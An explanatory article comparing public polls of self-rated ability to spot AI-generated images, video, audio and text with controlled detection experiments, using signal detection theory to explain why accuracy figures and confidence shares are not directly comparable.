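# Can people spot AI-generated media? Self-reported confidence compared with measured detection

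## What confidence surveys and detection tests measure

Synthetic media are images, video, audio, music or text made or substantially altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a news photograph with a generated crowd in the background and a song that no musician played. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that shows a real or realistic person doing or saying something they never did or said.

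Researchers have studied people's ability to recognise AI-generated media in two ways. Pollsters ask a sample of the public how good they think they are at it. Experimenters show volunteers a mixture of real and AI-made items, ask which is which, and count the mistakes. Both kinds of study usually produce a percentage, but the difference between the two percentages is not a measure of overconfidence, because they measure different things.

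### A poll question and a sorting task

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,023 American adults a typical confidence question between 9 and 15 June 2025. It began "How confident are you that you would be able to tell" and concerned whether AI or people had made pictures, video and text. Pew recruits respondents by randomly sampling residential addresses, so nearly every US adult has a chance of selection. This makes it a probability sample, unlike an opt-in panel of volunteers. Pew's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) reports that 3% were extremely confident, 9% very, 35% somewhat, 35% not too and 18% not at all, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample. Pew's summary for general readers, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, combines the bottom two answers to report that 53% lack confidence. In the same survey, 76%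 said that being able to tell was extremely or very important.

That survey measured people's opinions of their own ability and did not ask them to judge any pictures. Respondents answered from a general impression of themselves across three media at once, and had to decide for themselves how good the fakes would be and how often someone must be right to be "able to tell".

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, measured detection with a sorting task. They started with 70 real face photographs from a public collection. For each photograph, they had OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each write a prompt to recreate it and then generate a portrait from that prompt. This gave them 210 images, a third of them real. Volunteers, who mostly found the experiment through online communities and social media, saw one portrait at a time and pressed a button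 marked REAL or AI, with no time limit. After four practice portraits with the answers shown, they judged 20 without answers, ten real and five from each generator, with no identity repeated. The 1,664 adults in the final sample got 85.2% right on average, well above what most experiments with synthetic media report. After the last portrait, they rated their confidence in detecting AI images on a five-point scale, so the study includes both a measured score and a brief self-rating similar to Pew's.

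The 85.2% figure comes from a narrow test. Every image was a face portrait, every fake came from a generator available in July 2025, and the participants knew they were looking for fakes. Half of the images each person saw were AI-made. Experimenters usually set this share, called the prevalence, at one half, but nobody knows what it is in an ordinary social media feed.

### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

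When people sort items into AI-made and real, calling an AI-made item AI is a hit, and calling it real is a miss. Calling a real item AI is a false alarm, and calling it real is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that a person calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that they call AI. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a standard guide for psychologists, point out that these two rates fully describe performance on such a task. Accuracy, the share of all items that a person judges correctly, combines the two rates into one number, so people with the same accuracy can have different hit and false-alarm rates.

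Suppose two people each judge 10 real and 10 AI-made portraits. Person A is trusting. She says "AI" only three times and is right twice, so she has 2 hits and 1 false alarm. Person B is suspicious and says "AI" 17 times, with 9 hits and 8 false alarms. Including correct rejections (9 for A and 2 for B), both get 11 out of 20 right, or 55%.

The matching scores don't show that A accepts eight in ten fakes as real, while B rejects eight in ten genuine photographs. The scores would also differ if the mix of real and fake items changed. At the same error rates, in a feed of 100 items of which 10 are AI-made, A would catch 2 fakes and accept 81 real items, for an accuracy of 83%. B would catch 9 fakes and accept 18 real items, for 27%. If 90 of the 100 items were AI-made, A would score 27% and B would score 83%, although neither person's ability to judge pictures would have changed.

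### Separating skill from leaning

Signal detection theory is the usual way to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Psychologists first applied it in studies of perception, such as whether a listener has heard a faint tone, and later in memory research, lie detection, jury decisions and medicine. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from radiology, where a speaker in 1949 remarked that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This seemed disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that some of the disagreement came from how ready each radiologist was to call an image positive, rather than from how well each could see.

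The theory supposes that each item leaves the viewer with an impression of some strength, here an impression of how artificial the item looks. AI-made items give stronger impressions on average, but both kinds vary, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for real items and one for AI-made ones. The viewer sets a cut-off and says "AI" to anything above it. Two quantities then describe the viewer. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the distance between the viewer's cut-off and the neutral point where the curves cross. With AI-made items as the signal to detect, the formulas are:

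d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The centre of the curve is z(0.5), which is 0, while z(0.9) is about 1.28, z(0.2) about −0.84 and z(0.1) about −1.28. For person A, d′ is −0.84 − (−1.28), or 0.44, and c is −½ × (−0.84 − 1.28), or +1.06. For person B, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84, also 0.44, and c is −½ × (1.28 + 0.84), or −1.06.

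| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 10 AI-made items | 2 | 9 |
| False alarms, out of 10 real items | 1 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| d′ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| c | +1.06 | −1.06 |
| Accuracy if 10% of items were AI-made | 83% | 27% |

A positive c means a leaning towards "real" and a negative c a leaning towards "AI". The sign needs checking when comparing studies because, as Stanislaw and Todorov warn, some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula. Treating real items as the signal also reverses the direction.

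A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell real media from AI-generated media. For a viewer with no bias toward either answer, 60% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, 75% to about 1.35 and 85% to about 2.1. Bias lowers accuracy even when discrimination stays the same. An unbiased viewer with the same d′ as A and B, 0.44, would score about 59%, four points more than either of them.

A biased cut-off can reduce accuracy much more for a judge who is better at telling real images from AI-made ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, re-analysed the portrait data and gave the same images to 19 AI models. Participants in their twenties averaged 88.5% with a d′ of 2.33, and their c was close to zero, as it was in every age group. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% on the same mixture of images,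 with a higher d′ of 3.41 but a c of −0.97. It identified all 132 AI-made portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. With the same d′ and a neutral cut-off, it would have scored about 96%.

The distinction also matters when judging what a training course has taught. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), trainers showed analysts 50 AI-made images and only 7 real ones, which might simply have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Accuracy alone could not have ruled that out convincingly. After the training, d′ rose by 0.36 while c moved by only −0.12, a shift that chance could easily produce, so most of the gain looks like better discrimination.

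d′ and c can't be calculated for a person who catches every fake or never raises a false alarm, because the z of 0 or 1 is infinite. This happens often in a test of 20 items. A common correction adds 0.5 to each person's hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of AI-made items and the number of real items. Some statisticians recommend applying it to everybody, which would lower A's d′ from 0.44 to 0.35 and her c from 1.06 to 0.92. The correction also limits how high d′ can go on a short test. A perfect score on 10 real and 10 AI-made items gives a d′ of about 3.4, however sharp the viewer is. Kim and colleagues used this correction, and for young adults they also report a d′ calculated from pooled answers, which largely avoids the limit. It is 2.41, only slightly above the average of individual scores.

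d′ is unaffected by response bias only if the distributions for real and AI-generated media are both normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and it can't be tested with a task that allows only two answers. Testing it requires people to grade their answers, say from "certainly real" to "certainly AI".

Scores also depend on the design of the task. Some experimenters show a real item and an AI-made one together and ask which is which. The viewer compares the two and needs no cut-off, so a general readiness to say "AI" cannot affect the score. If the assumptions hold, a person with a d′ of 0.44 would be right about 62% of the time on such pairs, compared with 55% for A and B on single items. Two studies reporting 62% and 55% may therefore have tested people of identical ability.

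### What "confidence" can mean

Pew's question asks people to rate their general ability to spot AI-made content, with answers such as "I'm pretty good at telling when a picture is AI." Judgement-level confidence is how sure a person is about a single item they have just judged, such as "I'm 80% sure this portrait is AI." Someone may rate their general ability low and still feel certain about a particular face.

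Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a person says "70% sure" about each of 50 videos and is right about 35 of them, those judgements are well calibrated. Measuring calibration requires many judgements, each with its own confidence rating, so a single rating at the end is not enough. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged two sets of deepfake videos and gave one confidence level per set after finishing both rounds. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy on both sets. The researchers caution that this is not a complete evaluation of calibration, because they cannot tell whether participants felt surer when they were right, or whether the feedback participants received had changed their confidence.

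Kim and colleagues separately measure resolution, or whether people feel surer when they are right, as average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. Someone who says "60% sure" every time and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no resolution, so their confidence doesn't help distinguish the images they judged correctly from those they got wrong.

"Overconfidence" needs similar unpacking. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that psychologists had been using the word for three different errors:

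- Overestimation is expecting to get more items right than one does. Person A would overestimate herself if she expected 15 correct answers out of 20 and got her 11.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among other people than one's score warrants, as when someone claims a place in the top tenth and half the group scores better.
- Overprecision is being more certain of individual judgements than their accuracy warrants. A viewer who is 95% sure of each verdict, and right about seven in ten of them, is overprecise.

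A person can make one of these errors without making the others. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard quizzes while ranking themselves too low against others, and that both errors reverse on easy quizzes. A study that measures only one of the three errors therefore cannot settle whether people are "overconfident" at spotting fakes.

Overestimation and overprecision are also hard to distinguish in practice. In the older research, the most popular method is to ask people how sure they are of each answer. But someone who is on average 75% sure across 20 items has in effect predicted 15 correct answers, so being too sure of the individual answers is equivalent to overestimating the total. Moore and Healy suggest asking people about their performance over a whole set of items instead.

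### Shares of people and shares of items

Pew's 53% is the share of adults who picked one of the two lowest answers. The 85.2% in Kim and Kim's experiment is the share of portraits that the average participant sorted correctly. Because the first is a share of people and the second a share of items, the difference between them has no meaning.

Subtracting the average detection score from the percentage of people who say they are confident can give a misleading measure of overconfidence. Suppose every resident of a town says they are "somewhat confident" and correctly sorts 60% of items as real or AI-generated. Subtracting 60 from 100 gives a 40-point excess of confidence, even if each resident meant by "somewhat confident" that they would be right six times in ten. Now suppose 60% of residents say they are confident and score 50%, while the other 40% say they are not confident and score 75%.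 The average score is 60%, so the subtraction gives zero, even though the confident residents did no better than guessing.

The share of people counted as confident also depends on which answers the pollster includes. Counting only Pew's top two answers, 12% of Americans are confident; adding "somewhat" makes it 47%. Compared with 85.2% accuracy, the first figure would make the public underconfident by 73 points and the second by 38. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, a poll of 1,509 US adults a few weeks later, found 57% confident. It offered only two confident answers, "very" and "somewhat", along with two unconfident ones and "not sure". Accuracy requires no such cut-off and has a natural floor of about 50% on a balanced test, the score someone would get by guessing, whereas a poll can find that 5% of people are confident.

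Detection test results can also be reported as shares of people, and the figures look alarming. iProov, a company that sells identity checks, tested 2,000 British and American consumers on real and deepfake images and video. *Most Consumers Can't Identify AI-Generated Fakes* (2025), its report, states that only 0.1% could tell real from fake, meaning that they got every item right. On a hypothetical 20-item test, people with a 70% chance of getting each item right would get a perfect score less than 0.1% of the time, so iProov's figure is compatible with people doing far better than chance.

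Oman Observer's *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing* (2025) reported that 97% of people could not tell AI-generated music from human-made music. This widely quoted figure is a share of listeners, and it cannot be converted into the share of clips they misjudged. The polling firm Ipsos played two AI-generated clips and one human-made clip to 9,000 people. Deezer (2025), the streaming company that commissioned the survey, describes it as an online study of adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, with quotas to match national populations. If passing meant labelling all three clips correctly, a listener who flipped a coin for each would pass one time in eight, and a listener who called every clip human-made would always fail despite being right about one clip in three.

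Measuring the gap between confidence and performance requires both numbers from the same people on the same scale. Kim and Kim's participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 but scored from 0 to 100%, and nobody can say what percentage a "4" predicts. Such data can show whether more confident people score higher, and they did, with a rank correlation of 0.38 in Kim and colleagues' re-analysis. But the correlation would be the same if every participant had rated themselves half a step higher, so it can't show whether the group as a whole is overconfident.

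*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence on the same scales as performance. Before watching 18 short videos, nine of them AI-made, 973 US participants estimated how many they would identify correctly and where they would rank in skill among 100 American adults. After each video, they rated their certainty from 0% to 100%. Comparing the expected number correct with the actual number measures overestimation, comparing expected rank with actual rank measures overplacement, and comparing average certainty with the proportion correct measures overprecision. On average, participants ranked themselves too high, while the other two gaps were close to zero.

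Even here the scales are not exactly comparable. Participants placed themselves among American adults in general, but the researchers could rank them only against other participants, who came from an online panel. If the panel was better than the public at spotting AI video, some of the apparent overplacement was accurate. The certainty scale has a different problem because it starts at zero. With two possible answers, a person who has no idea should say 50%, and a person who is only 20% sure of "AI" should have answered "human". Older studies of confidence in two-option questions often ran the scale from 50% to 100% for this reason. Some people will use the numbers near zero to mean "I'm guessing", which lowers average certainty and can make a group look better calibrated than it is.

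## What people say about their ability to spot AI-made content

Most of the figures that the press quotes come from general self-ratings, and they look contradictory. According to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, only 12% of Americans feel confident that they could tell AI-made content from human-made content. According to Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, 71% feel confident that they could do so with video. The polls were only five months apart, and most of the gap comes from how the pollsters asked the question and how the answers were added up.

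### The main surveys

Pew Research Center and Verasight both asked about confidence. YouGov, a polling company with a volunteer panel, has asked in other ways. For *AI Usage* (2026), it asked American citizens to estimate how often they could tell real from AI-made material in each of five media. For *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a report by the media-monitoring company Meltwater, YouGov asked adults in seven countries to agree or disagree with a statement.

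| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults, probability sample | "How confident are you that you would be able to tell" whether AI or people made pictures, video and text | extremely 3, very 9, somewhat 35, not too 35, not at all 18 |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults, mixed recruitment | "How confident are you that you can tell whether content" is AI-generated (text, images, video) | very 16, somewhat 41, not very 21, not at all 12, not sure 10 |
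| Verasight, November 2025 | 1,000 US adults, mixed recruitment | "How confident are you in your ability to recognize AI-generated videos" | completely 11, fairly 34, somewhat 26, slightly 16, not at all 13 |
| Meltwater, February–March 2026 | 9,869 adults in seven countries, online | "I think I can spot AI-generated content" | agree 58, disagree 29 (average of countries) |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,082 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | "How often do you think you would be able to differentiate between" real and AI-made versions of five media | for video: always 10, usually 25, sometimes 30, rarely 11, never 10, not sure 14 |

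YouGov found that 35% of citizens thought they could always or usually tell when a video was made by AI. The figure was 31% for photos, 31% for voices, 25% for text and 22% for music.

Two more American surveys are harder to interpret because less is known about their questions. O'Rourke (2026), in *Can You Identify AI Content?*, reports a survey by the technology site CNET in which 44% of adults who use social media were confident they could tell real content from AI-created or AI-altered content. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes*, the question concerned photos and videos. O'Rourke gives neither the wording nor the answer options, so it is unclear whether the 44% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality* cites a YouGov survey of just over a thousand Americans in which 59% were confident,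 most of them "somewhat", and 41% were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

A more recent probability survey covers how easily people think they can judge accuracy, not whether they can spot AI-made content, so it does not fill the gap. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,036 American adults in July and August 2026. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 37% said it was easy to know whether information is true, and 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. People answering the second question already know that the information came from AI, so the 20% belongs in discussions of chatbot errors and should not appear beside the figures in the table.

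The Meltwater survey asked people in several countries the same question about whether they could spot AI-made content. Agreement was 66% in Canada, 64% in Australia and Singapore, 62% in the US and 61% in the UK, but only 48% in France and 47% in Germany. English is a main language in all five of the countries with higher agreement. Perhaps the French and German words for "spot" set a higher bar, or perhaps people there do rate themselves lower. General enthusiasm about AI does not explain the pattern, because Germany and Singapore were the two countries where most people felt excited about a future with more generative AI, and they are 17 points apart on this question.

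### Cutting Pew and Verasight at the same point

Verasight's 71% includes people who were "somewhat" confident, but Pew's 12% does not. Using the same cutoffs for all three confidence polls removes much of the disagreement between them.

| Share of respondents | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Verasight, July–August 2025 | Verasight, November 2025 (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than "somewhat" confident | 12% | 16% | 45% |
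| At least "somewhat" confident | 47% | 57% | 71% |
| "Not at all" confident | 18% | 12% | 13% |

People who told Pew they were "somewhat" confident account for 35 of the 59 percentage points between 12% and 71%. The difference between Verasight's two polls accounts for another 14. The remaining 10 points separate Pew's poll from Verasight's summer poll, which covered the same three media less than two months later.

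The 10-point gap between the two polls is too large to be explained by sampling error, which would account for about 3.5 points. The gap may have been even larger if Verasight, like Pew, had not offered a "not sure" answer, which one in ten of its respondents chose. If those respondents had otherwise split like everyone else, Verasight's confident share would have been 63% and the gap 16 points. If they had all chosen one of the two unconfident answers, the gap would have stayed at 10 points.

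Similar shares of respondents in the two polls were strongly confident, at 12% and 16%. The results differ among people near the middle, who chose between "somewhat" and "not too" or "not very" confident. Differences in sampling are a plausible reason. Pew interviews some members of its probability sample by telephone, so it reaches people who spend little time online. Verasight combines address sampling with random text messages and online targeting, which may bring in more people who are comfortable online. Pew also showed its question on the same screen as one about how important it is to be able to spot AI-made content, which could have made respondents more cautious. Separating these influences would take an experiment that gave each questionnaire to a random half of one sample.

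Verasight's November poll and Pew's used different answer scales, so the table row for answers above "somewhat" compares words of different strength. Four of Verasight's five answers express some degree of confidence, compared with three of Pew's five. A third of Verasight's respondents chose "fairly confident", which Pew didn't offer. A person who felt reasonably sure, but would hesitate to say "very", had to answer "somewhat" to Pew. This is why 45% of respondents in the November poll chose an answer above "somewhat", almost four times Pew's share.

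### How the form of the question matters

The Meltwater and YouGov surveys are useful to compare because the same company carried out both, about a month apart. In the US, 62% of respondents to the Meltwater survey agreed that they could spot AI-generated content, but only 35% in YouGov's said they could always or usually tell when a video was AI-generated, and 25% said the same of text. Including those who answered "sometimes" raises these shares to 65% and 52%. Someone who recognises AI content now and then can truthfully agree with "I think I can spot AI-generated content", and people tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them. An agree-or-disagree question can therefore produce high figures even if nobody exaggerates.

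Uncertain people seem to use "not sure" as a middle answer when a question doesn't offer one. Besides its question on five media, YouGov asked the same respondents whether they would be able to tell if a live-action film included an AI-generated character. The only answers were yes (39%), no (14%) and not sure (47%). When asked about video in general, 30% chose "sometimes" and 14% chose "not sure". A headline based on the film question could report that 39% of Americans think they could tell, but reporting that 61% do not would be misleading because only 14% said no.

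Pew asked about several media together, which hides differences between them. YouGov's respondents rated themselves 13 points higher for video than for music. Music also had the most "not sure" answers, 23%, but the gap is similar when those answers are excluded, at 41% for video and 29% for music.

All the questions in the first table are about "AI" content, and none mentions deepfakes, which are a narrower category and probably harder to spot. "AI-generated content" includes cartoonish pictures and stilted product descriptions that many people would recognise, whereas "deepfake" suggests a skilled forgery of a real person. If respondents make that distinction, self-ratings should be lower for deepfakes, but none of these pollsters compared the two words.

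### Who claims more ability

Confidence varies more with age than with anything else the pollsters measured, except perhaps ethnicity. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 45% of adults under 30 thought they could always or usually spot AI-made video, compared with 16% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 50% and 14% for voices, and 41% and 10% for text. Across the seven countries in the Meltwater survey, 80% of people aged 18 to 24 agreed that they could spot AI content, compared with 40% of those aged 55 and over. ZINE found a smaller difference, with 72% of Generation Z confident and 53% of baby boomers.

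In the YouGov survey, 57% of Hispanic respondents said they could "always" or "usually" spot AI-made video, compared with 28% of white respondents. Only 176 Hispanic people took part, and since Hispanic Americans are younger on average, age probably explains some of the difference.

Differences between men and women are smaller and less consistent. ZINE reports that 63% of men and 54% of women were confident. In YouGov's survey, men were more likely than women to be confident about video (36% to 32%) and music (25% to 18%), but only by one point about text.

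For video, 35% of people with a college degree and 34% of people without one thought they could always or usually tell if it was AI-made. Graduates chose the extreme answers less often, with 7% answering "always" and 7% "never", compared with 11% for each among people without degrees.

YouGov's published tables do not break down people's self-rated ability to recognise AI-made content by how much they use AI, but indirect evidence is against a simple link between use and confidence. In Pew's survey, 46% of Americans with postgraduate degrees said they interact with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of those with no more than a high school education. The gap by age was smaller, at 33% of adults under 30 and 19% of those 65 and over. If use were the main source of confidence, YouGov's self-ratings should rise with education at least as steeply as they fall with age, but they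 hardly rise at all. However, this compares groups across two different surveys, and heavy users could still be more confident than light users of the same age and education.

### Changes since 2024

YouGov has asked its question about five media in identical words three times, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the April 2026 survey. Each survey had between 1,080 and 1,150 respondents.

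| Medium | "Always" or "usually", March 2024 | August 2025 | April 2026 | "Never", March 2024 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 28% | 42% | 35% | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| Photos | 30% | 38% | 31% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Voices | 33% | 36% | 31% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Text | 27% | 33% | 25% | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Music | 23% | 28% | 22% | 6% | 7% | 12% |

Self-ratings rose between 2024 and 2025 and then fell in all five media. With samples of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of about five and a half points or more. The 14-point rise for video is well above that threshold, and the later falls for video, photos and text also exceed it, but the changes for voices do not. By April 2026 every medium except video was back within two points of its 2024 level. An earlier and larger poll, YouGov (2023), put photos at 31%, assuming that it listed the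 answers in the same order, so ratings for photos have changed little since 2023 apart from the high point in 2025.

By contrast, the share answering "never" roughly doubled, or more, in every medium between August 2025 and April 2026, which chance cannot plausibly explain. For photos, the increase since 2024 came from people who would have said "rarely". The two answers together made up 23% in both years, but "never" grew from 4% to 10%. For text and voices, the combined share also rose.

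Over the same eight months, the share of YouGov's respondents who use AI tools at least daily rose from 11% to 21%, while people's ratings of their own detection ability fell. A plausible explanation is that people who generate images themselves discover how good the fakes have become, but the polls cannot confirm this because they did not follow individuals over time.

The questions before this one also changed. In the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the questions published just before it were about how well AI performs professional tasks. In 2026, respondents had just considered whether AI tools should be allowed to produce things like sexual images of children or instructions for making weapons, which may have made them warier. Each survey also included around 60 questions that YouGov did not publish.

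### What a self-rating leaves open

The age gap could mean that young adults are better at recognising AI content, or only that they are more willing to say they are. ZINE favours the second explanation, suggesting that social pressure makes young people feel they ought to appear digitally fluent, while older people feel free to admit confusion. Its survey did not measure skill, so this is a guess, and the survey does not support the first explanation either.

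Some people are also confident despite being regularly unsure. In the ZINE survey, 59% were confident that they could tell, and 61% said that several times a week they come across content they cannot identify as real or AI, so at least 20% of respondents must belong to both groups. Their answers can be consistent, since a person can recognise most AI content and still meet a few doubtful items every week. But people who say they are confident are not necessarily claiming to be right every time, or even to usually have an opinion.

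Some survey questions leave out half of the task. Verasight's November question covered recognising AI-generated videos, which corresponds to the hit rate, but not recognising genuine ones. A viewer who dismisses almost everything as fake could truthfully report complete confidence, however many genuine videos they reject. YouGov's wording, "differentiate between", covers both kinds of mistake, although respondents may not think about it so carefully. Some people do lean towards suspicion. In ZINE's survey, 12% of respondents said they assume that questionable content is fake, and only 2% said they assume it is real.

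Low confidence is also poor evidence of low ability, because people who doubt their own eye may check more carefully. O'Rourke suggests, based on CNET's 44% figure, that social media users may be exposed to disinformation and fraud, but 72% of users in that survey said they take steps to find out whether images or videos are real. To do so, 60% relied on visual cues such as odd lighting or distorted hands, 30% looked for labels, 25% searched for the item elsewhere, and 5% used detection software. A quarter did nothing. Whether these habits work depends on how well people can read the cues, which the survey did not measure.

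The headline of Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) presents a survey finding as a fact about people's ability. Checking that claim would require testing the same respondents.

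## How well people tell real from AI-made content in controlled tests

Papers on deepfakes often begin by stating that people detect them at about chance level. They usually cite *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. The researchers searched databases in June and October 2024, found 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total, and averaged the detection rates for each medium.

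| Medium | Results combined | Average detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people do not detect deepfakes significantly more often than chance.

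### Whether 55.5% means guessing

The 55.5% is a hit rate, so it leaves out how people judged real items, and 50% is not its chance level. Someone who cannot tell real from fake but says "fake" 80% of the time will catch 80% of fakes. At a hit rate of 55.5%, viewers who also call 55.5% of real items fake have a d′ of 0, meaning they cannot tell the two apart. Their d′ is 0.39 if they call 40% of real items fake, and 0.81 if they call 25% fake.

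The abstract gives no matching rate for real items. It does report that the d′ values did not differ significantly from chance, which is better evidence for the conclusion but doesn't establish that d′ is zero. The studies disagree so much that the interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, and a modest ability to tell real from AI-made content could easily go undetected in averages this imprecise.

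The review's preprint, *As good as chance*, makes a stronger claim, that "participants have a 39% chance of detecting deepfakes", and the published abstract repeats the number, which comes from an odds ratio of 0.64. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so odds of 0.64 correspond to a probability of 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 39%. But an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, and the same conversion works only if the second set is exactly 1, a 50% probability. For example, the ratio might compare the odds of judging a fake correctly with the odds of judging a real item correctly. If people judge 75% of real items correctly, their odds on those are 3, their odds on fakes are 0.64 × 3 = 1.92, and they detect 66% of fakes.

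The 39% is also hard to reconcile with the 55.5% in the same abstract, and the gap for audio is slightly larger, at 45% against 62%. If the ratio does compare fakes with real items, the two results are consistent. A hit rate of 55.5% and a ratio of 0.64 then imply that people judge about 66% of real items correctly, for an accuracy of about 61% and a d′ of about 0.55, which is poor but above chance. This estimate is rough because Diel and colleagues combined 67 results for the hit rate and 62 for the ratio.

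In their review *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 51 experiments from 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, which they found to be above chance, and people judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Because this figure covers both real and fake faces, the right benchmark is 50%. An unbiased viewer who scores 56.1% has a d′ of about 0.31.

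Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and judged them too different to average. Some studies asked for a forced choice and others for a rating, and one scored answers by certainty, so a person who was 82% sure and correct earned 0.82. Participants saw between one and 100 fakes each, depending on the study. The material also overlaps little with that of Stockner and colleagues, because Somoray, Miller and Holmes excluded invented faces and kept only fakes that imitate an existing person, mostly videos with sound.

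All three reviews find that results vary widely between studies, and the two that calculated average accuracy put it a little over 55%. Their conclusions differ on whether that is better than guessing. People probably do slightly better than guessing on still faces. For other media, Diel and colleagues' average doesn't show whether they do, and individual experiments that report both kinds of error are more useful.

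### One test across several media

Cooke and colleagues (2025), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested images, silent video, audio, and video with sound in online surveys that imitated a news feed. They made the synthetic items with publicly available tools and did not tell the 1,276 participants how many to expect. Accuracy was 51.2% overall, 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio, and 54.5% for video with sound.

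Participants recognised 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. They also judged 35.4% of the authentic items to be synthetic, so their d′ was only about 0.09, and "close to chance" is a fair description here. They leaned towards answering "real", with a c of about +0.33.

Sound raised accuracy slightly, from 50.7% to 55.9%, on the 30 clips that appeared in both silent and full versions. Fakes with a synthetic picture and a genuine soundtrack were harder to catch (43.4%) than fakes in which both were synthetic (49.0%), perhaps because a genuine voice makes the picture more believable. Participants did slightly better when the speaker used a language they knew. Those who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those who had never heard of it scored 51.1%.

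The survey left out captions, comments and any chance to check a source, all of which people can use outside a laboratory. It therefore measured how well people can tell real from AI-made content only by looking and listening.

### Images

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested people on images chosen to be hard to tell apart. He gave the image generator Midjourney v7 the captions of photographs of men and women from a public collection, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. On a public website, 165 people completed 233 rounds of 20 images and classified 53.8% of the images correctly. They recognised 55.8% of the photographs and 51.8% of the AI images, a d′ of about 0.19. Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional networks, so he thinks participants knew more about AI than most people do.

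By contrast, participants in Kim and Kim's portrait test averaged 85%. Both tests used models from 2024 or 2025, so a newer generator cannot explain the gap. Results from an experiment with five generators suggest a better explanation.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) recruited 524 people for *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They showed each person faces from one of five image generators. Three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one neural network makes images while another tries to tell them from photographs. The other two were Stable Diffusion 3.5, which makes pictures from written prompts, and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants judged ten faces one at a time and ten pairs in which one face was real. The table gives their scores before any training.

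| Generator | Released | Single images | Pairs | Pairs, predicted from single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The last column shows what signal detection theory predicts for an unbiased viewer who has the same d′ in both tasks. The predictions are within four points of the results, so the theory is enough to explain why people do better with pairs.

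The two newest generators produced the faces that were easiest to spot. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how visible the flaws are. More than half of the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 faces they inspected looked too perfect, which viewers notice at a glance, while StyleGAN3 leaves small diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that are clear only under magnification.

The choice of real photographs probably matters too. Guo and colleagues took theirs from a collection of Flickr portraits that Nvidia used to train StyleGAN2, so that generator was trained to produce images in the same style as the real photographs. Models that work from prompts produce images that look more like advertisements, which stand out next to Flickr portraits. Kim and Kim used the same Flickr collection with prompted generators, which may be one reason for their high scores. Pavão's photographs came from elsewhere, and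 he discarded any AI image that looked stylised.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

In some experiments, people do worse than guessing at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. Researchers attribute this to hyperrealism, the tendency to judge AI-generated faces as real more often than photographs of actual people.

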